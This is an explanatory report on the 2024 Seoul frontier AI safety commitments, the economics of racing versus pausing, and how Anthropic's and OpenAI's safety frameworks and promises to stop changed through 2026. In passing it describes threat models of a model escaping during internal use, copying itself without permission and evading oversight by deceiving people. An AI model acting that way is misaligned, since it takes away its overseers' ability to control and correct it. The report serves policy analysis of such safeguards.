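# The 2024 Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the AI companies' 2026 calls for slower development

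## Background: frontier AI, safety pledges and the difficulty of slowing down alone

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies that build artificial intelligence promised to set limits on the danger their most capable models may pose, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep within those limits. By 2026 several of them wanted to go further. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argued that the whole field should advance more slowly, or that the world should at least be able to slow it. The recurring obstacle was competition, because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival.

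### Frontier models and the stages of building one

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) uses much the same definition but also includes some narrow systems with harmful abilities. Models lose frontier status as the technology improves. OpenAI's GPT-4, which set the standard in March 2023, stopped being a frontier model long ago.

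Few companies can afford to work at the frontier of AI. When Anthropic raised the idea of a joint pause in June 2026, Fortune (2026) took Anthropic to mean a pause with its rivals OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company). Chinese developers are close behind. Many of them publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy.

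A developer begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns from a huge body of data. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse dangerous requests, and often improves its skill at work such as programming. The company's own staff then start using the model, sometimes well before it is released to the public. A company can hold a model back at any of these stages, but doing so at one stage can leave the others no slower.

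### Pausing, pacing, delaying a release, promising to stop

A pause is a complete but temporary stop to a particular activity. A company can pause one training run, for example, and carry on with everything else.

Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities improve, without stopping, so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made it the centre of his proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause in AI development both infeasible and undesirable, but still asked for a slowdown. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi quotes Daniel Eth's comparison between the two, in which pausing means stepping on the brakes and pacing means choosing not to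 bolt a rocket engine onto a car already doing 65 miles an hour.

Delaying a finished model's release may do little to slow development of the next one, because the company's own researchers can still use it. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about Mythos Preview, which they were already using before its release. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

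The Seoul commitments are promises to stop at a threshold, which is a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, that triggers safeguards or a halt. A company can keep such a promise and still work at full speed for years, as long as its models stay below the threshold or its safeguards are ready when they reach it. A company sets out its thresholds, the tests for them and its response in a document called a safety framework.

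### Why a company hesitates to slow down alone

Companies have selfish reasons to be careful, since accidents bring lawsuits and unsafe products sell badly. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a 2019 paper, acknowledges that a company certain of being first would spend as much on safety as regulators, courts and customers made worthwhile. Without that certainty, it may spend less, because being careful takes time and a competitor could get there first.

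Two companies can both want a slower pace and fail to get it. Suppose that A and B serve a market worth 12 units of profit, and that a serious AI disaster would wipe it out for both. If both slow down, no disaster happens and each earns 6. If only one slows down, the chance of disaster is one in four, which leaves an expected profit of 9. The company that races gets 8 of this because its model is better, and the other gets 1. If both race, the chance of disaster rises to one in two, and each has an expected profit of 3. Each company therefore expects to earn more by racing, whatever the other does.

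| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 1, B earns 8 |
| **A races** | A earns 8, B earns 1 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

If B slows, A gets 6 by slowing and 8 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 3 by racing. Racing therefore gets A two more units whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each by both slowing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used the term in the summer of 2026 for the companies' position.

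Suppose the two companies can inspect each other. They agree to slow down, and each warns that it will race as soon as it catches the other racing. A company that cheats still earns 8 if it isn't caught, but it earns 3 if its rival catches it early enough, because the two then end up in an open race. If the chance of being caught in time is *p*, the expected payoff from cheating is 8(1 − *p*) + 3*p*, or 8 − 5*p*, which is less than the 6 from honesty once *p* exceeds 40%. Inspection therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but neither company will pay more than 3 units for it, because keeping the agreement is worth only 3 units more to each than an open race.

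In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan finds the same condition in a fuller model of two rival countries. Restraint can hold when the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either side gains by cooperating. Racing is also a stable outcome in the model, so verification makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

Gan adds that a static table leaves out the chips that accumulate during a pause. A country that cheats in the second year has far more computing power than one that cheats in the first, so it closes a given gap sooner and leaves the other side less time to respond. In Gan's worked example, the follower would need 12 months to catch a halted leader at the start of a pause but only 5.74 months two years in, and the agreement stops being supportable after month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to month 31.8, while doubling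 it makes the agreement unsupportable from the first day. Gan offers these figures as an illustration, with inputs that rest on judgement, so the direction of the effect matters more than the exact numbers.

The same model suggests that a leader that slows down alone may stay ahead for longer than the length of its lead implies. Gan's follower starts six months behind but takes twelve months to catch up with a leader that stops, because most of its early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and there are fewer of these left to learn as the gap closes. The twelve-month figure is an assumption that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so it does not prove that catching up would take that long.

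The danger of the race matters as much as how well anyone can monitor it. In the table, two companies that both race gain nothing, but real companies might gain a great deal by getting better products sooner. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two reckless players earn 2 points each per round and two careful ones earn 1. If the game has no danger, there is no dilemma, because both players do better by racing. Mutual caution earns more points only once a reckless player's risk of losing everything can rise above roughly 13%. An executive who thinks the real danger is below the equivalent real-world threshold will prefer to race even with perfect inspection. This is one reason arguments about slowing down so often become arguments about how bad things could get.

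*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), extends this analysis to two profit-seeking firms that can adjust their speed at any moment. In its basic model, safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the chance of a disaster that would end both firms' profits grows as the better AI model gets further ahead of that research. The paper finds that when the danger is low, permanent joint pacing cannot hold. When the danger is intermediate, either racing or pacing can be sustained, depending on what each firm expects of the other. When it is high, the paper's pacing strategy can be sustained without government involvement, but all-out racing cannot. This is more hopeful than the simple table's result, but it assumes that the firms see each other's progress as it happens. If a firm can hide its internal capabilities until deployment, pacing becomes harder to sustain,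 because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. A long gap between internal use and public release makes this concealment possible.

In reality there are also more than two companies, and inspecting them is hard. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a developer who continued in secret could take the lead. It said that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who was ahead.

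### From the pause letter to Bletchley

The best-known early call for a pause came from outside the leading companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter addressed the problem in the table by asking for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and covered all key actors. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. Laboratories and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules for outsiders to audit, while work on existing systems could continue.

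More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning. It did not lead to the pause. Amodei later judged that the idea had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) committed the companies to having experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour before major public releases, guarding unreleased weights against theft, sharing information about risks, and publishing reports on what their models could and could not do. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall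 than any then on the market.

None of the eight promises required a company to stop, whatever its tests found. In the last, the companies promised to develop and deploy frontier systems to help with problems such as cancer and climate change. The Associated Press reporters O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

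A single company, Anthropic, made the promise to stop that autumn. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, written with help from ARC Evals, an evaluation group now called METR, took effect on 19 September (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its then-current model, Claude 2, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tests for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

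For each level, the policy named security measures that Anthropic had to have in place before training went further, and others it needed before anyone used the model. If the models improved faster than the measures, Anthropic would pause training, delay deployment, or both. The policy separated training from use because delaying a release could not prevent thieves from stealing the model, or a sufficiently capable model from escaping during internal use.

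Anthropic also ruled out using a rival's equally dangerous model to justify its own. The promise was principled, but it could leave the company in the worst position, slowing down while others raced.

OpenAI followed on 18 December with a trial version of its own framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The company would grade each model from "low" to "critical" on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act by itself. It would deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place, and would develop it further only if it scored "high" or lower. A model rated "high" could therefore be developed further but not deployed. The ability to do AI research without human help was one way for a model to reach "critical". OpenAI would grade its own models, and it described its thresholds as speculative.

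The British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, between those two documents. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that frontier models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", on purpose or by accident. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) calls it the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. The declaration committed governments to study the risks together but did not limit what anyone could build.

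The more practical results concerned testing. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), several countries and the companies present agreed that governments would help test the next generation of models before release, and Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do its share. Some participants also suggested testing models early in training, making developers prove a model safe before deploying it, and eventually turning voluntary promises into law. The participants left these proposals for later meetings, the next in South Korea.

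Even the agreed testing started slowly. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to give the British institute access to their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not done so, according to Politico reporting cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

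## May 2024: what the companies promised in Seoul

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the next meeting, the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day they announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI had each written a safety framework in 2023, and all sixteen companies now promised to publish one before the following summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025.

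### Who signed

Nine of the first sixteen companies were American, according to the list in Fiona Jackson's report for TechRepublic (2024). On 7 February 2025, the Friday before the Paris summit, MLex (2025) reported that four more had joined.

| Home country | First signatories, May 2024 | Additions by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
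| China | Zhipu.ai | 01.ai, MiniMax |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

Both Gulf signatories are from the United Arab Emirates. Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese company among the original signatories, and later additions brought the number to three. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek never joined. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that these four signed a separate Chinese pledge in December 2024. The pledge committed them to assessing the safety of their models before making them public.

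### The text, outcome by outcome

The text has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes". AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces it in full.

Outcome 1 covers risk management and takes up five of the eight paragraphs. In the first, the companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout each model's life. They must do this before deploying a model, but before and during training only "as appropriate". A company could therefore finish training a model and let its own staff use it before making the first assessment the text strictly requires. The companies should also consider the results of internal and external tests, again "as appropriate".

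The second paragraph requires each company to set out the threshold at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to check whether its models have reached that threshold or are getting close. The company should explain how it chose the threshold and give examples of intolerable situations. It should also take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but no one outside the company has to approve the threshold.

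The companies may define a threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of the risk, by the safeguards in place or by how people will use the model. A capability threshold might be the ability to find and exploit serious software flaws without human help. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. American aviation rules, for example, allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are better in principle, but that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions. It advises companies to decide first how much risk is acceptable, use that to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then rely mainly on tests for those capabilities.

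In the third paragraph, the companies promise to explain how they will find and apply mitigations (measures that reduce risk, such as changing a model's behaviour or guarding its unreleased weights). The fourth covers what happens when a model reaches a threshold, and includes the promise to stop. In the fifth, the companies promise to keep investing in their ability to do all this. That should include checking whether their mitigations still work.

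Outcome 2 is one paragraph on governance. In it, the companies promise to follow the first five paragraphs, partly by assigning staff, responsibilities and enough resources. The text does not provide for an outside body to enforce this or a penalty for failing.

Outcome 3 covers transparency and has the widest exceptions. A company will report publicly on how it carries out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It should share what it cannot publish with trusted actors, including its home government, "as appropriate". It must also explain "how, if at all," outsiders help to assess its models, its framework and its adherence to that framework, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

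According to the introduction, the companies' approaches "may evolve", provided that the companies tell the public and give reasons. Read literally, this also lets a company loosen its own limits later without breaking its commitments.

### The promise to stop

Under the fourth paragraph, each company will set up processes to develop and deploy a model further only if it assesses that the "residual" risk, the risk left after mitigation, would stay below the company's threshold. "In the extreme", it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risk below that threshold.

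A company can therefore sell a model that would be very dangerous without safeguards, if it believes that its safeguards are good enough. The company is obliged to stop only if it concludes that no available safeguard would be enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for governments, calls such promises "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model reaches a certain level, the company takes a certain step.

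The promise covers development as well as deployment, though some summaries mention only deployment. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, described the thresholds as points beyond which companies "won't release their models". The part about development is hard to apply because a company has to know that a model is too dangerous before it finishes building it, and the commitments require assessments during training only "as appropriate".

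The deployment half is easier to apply, but timing matters here too. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2024) compared the promise to a kill switch. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights it has let anyone download, so its last real chance to stop an open model comes before release. Two of the signatories, Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute, used the announcement to advertise their open releases.

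The commitments do not require companies to slow AI development in general. The signatories accepted no cap on computing power, no minimum time between models and no limit on how fast capabilities may improve. A company that halted one model could immediately start training another. The signatories also promised to develop and deploy frontier models to help with "the world's greatest challenges", repeating one of the White House commitments of 2023.

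### A worked case

Suppose a company has nearly finished a model that is good at breaking into computer networks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the expected harm from a type of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success. This example uses that method with invented numbers.

The company first sets its threshold, deciding that it would not tolerate a model that adds more than $1 billion a year to the expected damage from cybercrime. No test can measure this directly, so the company also chooses a warning line. It will estimate the harm for any model that completes a simulated attack on a corporate network in at least five attempts out of ten. Outsiders can read these limits in the company's framework, if they are specific enough, and argue that they are too high, but only the company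 can change them.

The model then succeeds six times in the test. The company chose the simulation, the date and how hard to try to bring out the model's full ability. A less thorough attempt might have produced only four successes, and no further questions would have followed. An outsider could repeat the test only with access to the unreleased model, which the commitments do not guarantee. Testing the public version later might not settle the matter. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, points out in *Safety first?* (2024) that small changes to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so tests of one version may reveal little about another.

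To estimate the harm, the company assumes that without the model, criminals make 2,000 attempts a year at this kind of attack, succeed 2% of the time and do $20 million of damage with each success. If everyone could use the model without safeguards, there would be 3,000 attempts, and 5% would succeed.

- Without the model: 2,000 × 0.02 × $20 million = $0.8 billion
- With the model: 3,000 × 0.05 × $20 million = $3.0 billion
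- Added by the model: $2.2 billion

The added harm is more than twice the limit. If the company publishes its assumptions, an outsider can compare the first line with crime statistics, although those are rough too. Anterola and colleagues use about $500 billion for the yearly damage from all cybercrime worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The second line describes a situation that does not exist yet, so an outsider has little to compare it with.

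Finally, the company considers its safeguards. It plans to train the model to refuse suspicious requests, check who its customers are and watch for misuse. It estimates that these measures would prevent 60% of the added harm, leaving $880 million. This is below the limit, so the company can release the model without breaking its promise. If it had estimated 50%, $1.1 billion would have remained, and the company would have needed to find better safeguards or hold the model back.

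The break-even point is about 55%, so a small change in the estimate of how much different release conditions reduce harm decides whether the model goes on sale. Anterola and colleagues found the data weakest for this estimate and strongest for the total damage from cybercrime. An outsider with access could attack the safeguards and count how often they fail, but that would not show how many criminals would give up or switch to another company's model.

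If the company held the model back, outsiders might never find out. The commitments call for public transparency in general, but they do not require a company to announce a halt or even to reveal that the model exists.

An independent reviewer with access to the company's records could check much more. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes reviewers who interview staff and inspect internal reports, monitoring systems and code. Here, a reviewer could confirm that the company ran the test, recorded six successes and got the approvals its framework requires. Whether 60% was a sensible estimate, or $1 billion a sensible limit, is a separate question about the framework's adequacy. By May 2025, only Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

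Rival companies, like other outsiders, cannot easily tell whether a competitor made a careful estimate or picked a convenient one, so the Seoul commitments did little to ease the fear that others would cheat. Even if every company had complied fully, they would not have been under equal restraint, because each chose its own limits. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues found that the leading companies' thresholds still differed substantially and often depended on internal tests that outsiders could not verify.

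### The governments' promise of shared thresholds

Governments had planned to help with this. On 22 May, the second day of the summit, 27 countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which the Australian government published in full in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers said they would work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risks from frontier AI would be severe without mitigation. They hoped to have proposals ready for discussion before the Paris summit.

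The ministers also named two kinds of dangerous ability a model might have: meaningfully helping non-state groups make, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They gave no numbers for either and did not commit to stopping a model that had them.

The home governments of every company on the first list except Zhipu.ai signed. China took part in the day's discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but did not sign.

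Shared thresholds would have made the companies' promises easier to compare and given the companies less choice in setting their own limits. Koessler and colleagues argued that regulators were ultimately the most legitimate actors to set limits on risk, since the public bears it. But as of January 2026, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), nobody had published an authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds. The companies had made more progress by then, though not all of them had met the deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks from the twenty signatories.

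### Reception in 2024

The British government announced the commitments under the title *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East agree safety commitments*. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called it a world first for so many leading AI companies, from so many places, to agree to the same commitments. His claim had some merit, since the White House commitments had contained no promise to stop.

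Several outside experts welcomed the agreement as a first step. Bengio was pleased that companies had committed to halt dangerous models until they could make them safe, but said that regulation would have to accompany voluntary promises. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. That seems right, since critics can compare a company's conduct with the limits it has published.

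Others thought the companies had kept too much control. Fran Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, objected to companies deciding both what was dangerous and what to do about it. She wanted regulation, and institutions able to set limits on behalf of the people affected. Joseph Thacker of the security company AppOmni noted that the announcement listed no consequences for a company that broke its commitments.

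Matt Davies, also of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared AI with medicines in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*. Drug companies help design safety tests, but a regulator decides whether the evidence is good enough and can keep a product off the market. Davies thought governments should get a similar power before negotiating, because in a voluntary system the companies "can simply decide to walk away". Adam Cantwell-Corn of the campaign group Connected by Data described voluntary rules as a familiar way for powerful industries to avoid binding ones.

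Jamie Moles of the security company ExtraHop was unimpressed by the commitments, noting that OpenAI had just disbanded its team for long-term AI risks. But he doubted that politicians could regulate a technology they did not fully understand. He wanted companies to show specific cases in which they had slowed or stopped development.

The critics' best evidence was that most of the developers had reportedly not yet provided the testing access promised around the Bletchley summit. Giving a government institute access to a model before its release is a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning the model, and easier for others to check. The institute could not compel developers to give it access, and it could not have blocked a release even after a bad test result. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough given this, and when it would push for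 mandatory ones. A spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

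## 2025 to early 2026: what the signatories delivered and how the promises to stop were rewritten

In May 2025, three months after their deadline at the Paris summit, twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories were on METR's list of published safety frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. xAI had only a draft when the summit opened and did not finish it until August. The eight that had not published, including all three Chinese signatories, were 01.ai, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. The count was still twelve in December.

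Even when a company had a framework, it was unclear what it had to tell the public when it released a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published the model card, a short report on a model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model beforehand. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. The Seoul text partly supported Google, because it requires an assessment before deployment but sets no date for publishing the results. The "experimental" label was a weaker defence, because the public was already using the model.

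### What the frameworks were worth on paper

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded all twelve documents for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores each document on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

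A company that copied the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54% in the study, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification: finding the dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation: setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 39% |

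Governance had the most room for easy improvement, perhaps because older industries have already worked out how to organise it. But seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%.

Even the best practices were weak in risk analysis and evaluation, which includes thresholds. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. The frameworks used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for unforeseen dangers. They mostly described research they hoped to do on the danger of losing control of a model.

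Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for drastic steps such as pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final say. Outsiders therefore could not predict what a company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that has promised to consider a pause can comply by considering one briefly and deciding against it.

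The low scores may partly reflect that AI companies have had only a few years to develop their methods, while aviation has had decades. The study also graded written commitments, so a careless company with a good document would outscore a careful one with a thin document. The scores therefore can't show that Anthropic was safer than Cohere. The finding about vague wording is more reliable, because anyone can check it against the documents.

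### Whether companies kept the promises they had already made

The White House commitments of 2023 were older, so there was more conduct to examine. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) scored the sixteen companies that had signed by then, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. It split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its systems. A company got a point on a question if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

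The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, took the top six places. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. A company may guard its weights well and have good reasons not to publish how, and only one of the eight White House promises was about public reporting. But the main problem the study identified was that nobody had set up a way to monitor the promises, so more than a year later the public couldn't tell whether a company that disclosed nothing had also done nothing. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, and that companies report on their progress, for example after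 six months.

Independent compliance reviews are another remedy. Homewood and colleagues argue that staff follow rules more closely when they expect a review, and that reviewers catch lapses a company has missed. Reviews would also give rivals reliable evidence about each other, which is useful because some companies, including OpenAI and Meta, judge acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released.

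The reviews take up managers' time, may reach the wrong conclusion and give outsiders access to secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access customer data from the bank Capital One.

A company can limit these risks by narrowing the review, but a narrower review uncovers less. In the lightest version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm looks at policies and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the fullest version, accountants and technical experts also inspect code and monitoring systems every year, and the company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in the key areas. Only a review close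 to the fullest version would give a rival much evidence of whether the company would really stop.

Anthropic's disclosures in October 2024 suggest what a review might find. The company reported several small departures from its own policy during the first year. For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe. It responded to the lateness by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that this would avoid rushed work. The change shows the limits of checking compliance, since a company can always comply by changing the rule.

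### OpenAI's halt and the exception for rivals

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced its 2023 trial framework, which had graded a model's risk with safeguards in place. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) grades the model's capabilities first and judges the safeguards separately. It has two capability levels, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI.

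OpenAI may release a High model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For a Critical model, OpenAI must have safeguards that meet the same standard during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

The bar for Critical is high. A model could reach it in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. In self-improvement, one sign would be AI producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and keeping up that speed for several months.

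For each of the three areas, OpenAI promised that if a model reached the Critical level, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. OpenAI had not yet specified them in April 2025, so a Critical model would have triggered an immediate halt. But OpenAI itself sets the standard for ending a halt, and no outsider can call or prolong one. An internal group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

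Under the 2025 text, OpenAI may also lower its own requirements in an area where another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

There is a reasonable argument for this exception. If criminals can already use an unguarded model to break into hospitals, strict limits on an equally capable OpenAI model will prevent fewer attacks, because criminals will use the unguarded one. The limits would still burden legitimate customers. But other companies can reason the same way, and if several adopt the exception, each needs to be only slightly more careful than the least careful developer. Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk against competitors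 could let standards weaken collectively over time. OpenAI's conditions slow that process, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. Early coverage focused on what OpenAI had removed. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, led with the removal of mass manipulation and disinformation from the critical risks. OpenAI argued in the framework that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. It said it would address persuasion through its usage rules, which ban political campaigning, and by investigating misuse.

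The halt clause got its first real test in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a coming model, Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the framework as having committed the company to pausing development at that point. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company suspended much of its work on Astra but continued some training and testing under tighter security. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model was Critical, the first it had placed at that level. It has since released Astra, citing stronger protections against misuse and misalignment (a model pursuing aims or using means that its developers did not intend).

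Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether the new controls met the framework's Critical standard, and the framework left that judgement to OpenAI. The company had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, eleven days after deciding that Astra might have reached that level, it was still saying that it would update the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting it.

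### Anthropic withdraws its unilateral promise

Anthropic's stop clause started out firmer and changed more. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy kept the original duty to pause if safety measures fell behind, but dropped some of the fixed tests. Instead, Anthropic would have to argue that a model was safely below each threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, which took effect that May, set out what the company would do if a model needed level 3 safeguards that it could not put in place immediately. Anthropic would first look for temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If there were none, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the pretraining of any other model it found to be at least as capable. Training could resume once the level 3 security standard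 was in place and Anthropic had established that it was enough for the new model, even if the safeguards against misuse by customers were not ready.

This was about as concrete as a promise to stop had become, with a trigger, a measurement and a condition for starting again. Anthropic thought it would rarely need the harsher steps, since temporary measures would usually be enough. A footnote contained an exception much like OpenAI's. If a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. The exception was already a move away from Anthropic's position in 2023, when it refused to use a rival's dangerous model as an excuse.

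On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy entirely. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The level of safety Anthropic considers necessary for the most advanced models is now an industry recommendation that the company says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

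Anthropic's reason was that a careful developer that stopped alone would let those with the weakest protections set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Within months it was asking for a way for all developers to slow down together.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers.

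- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
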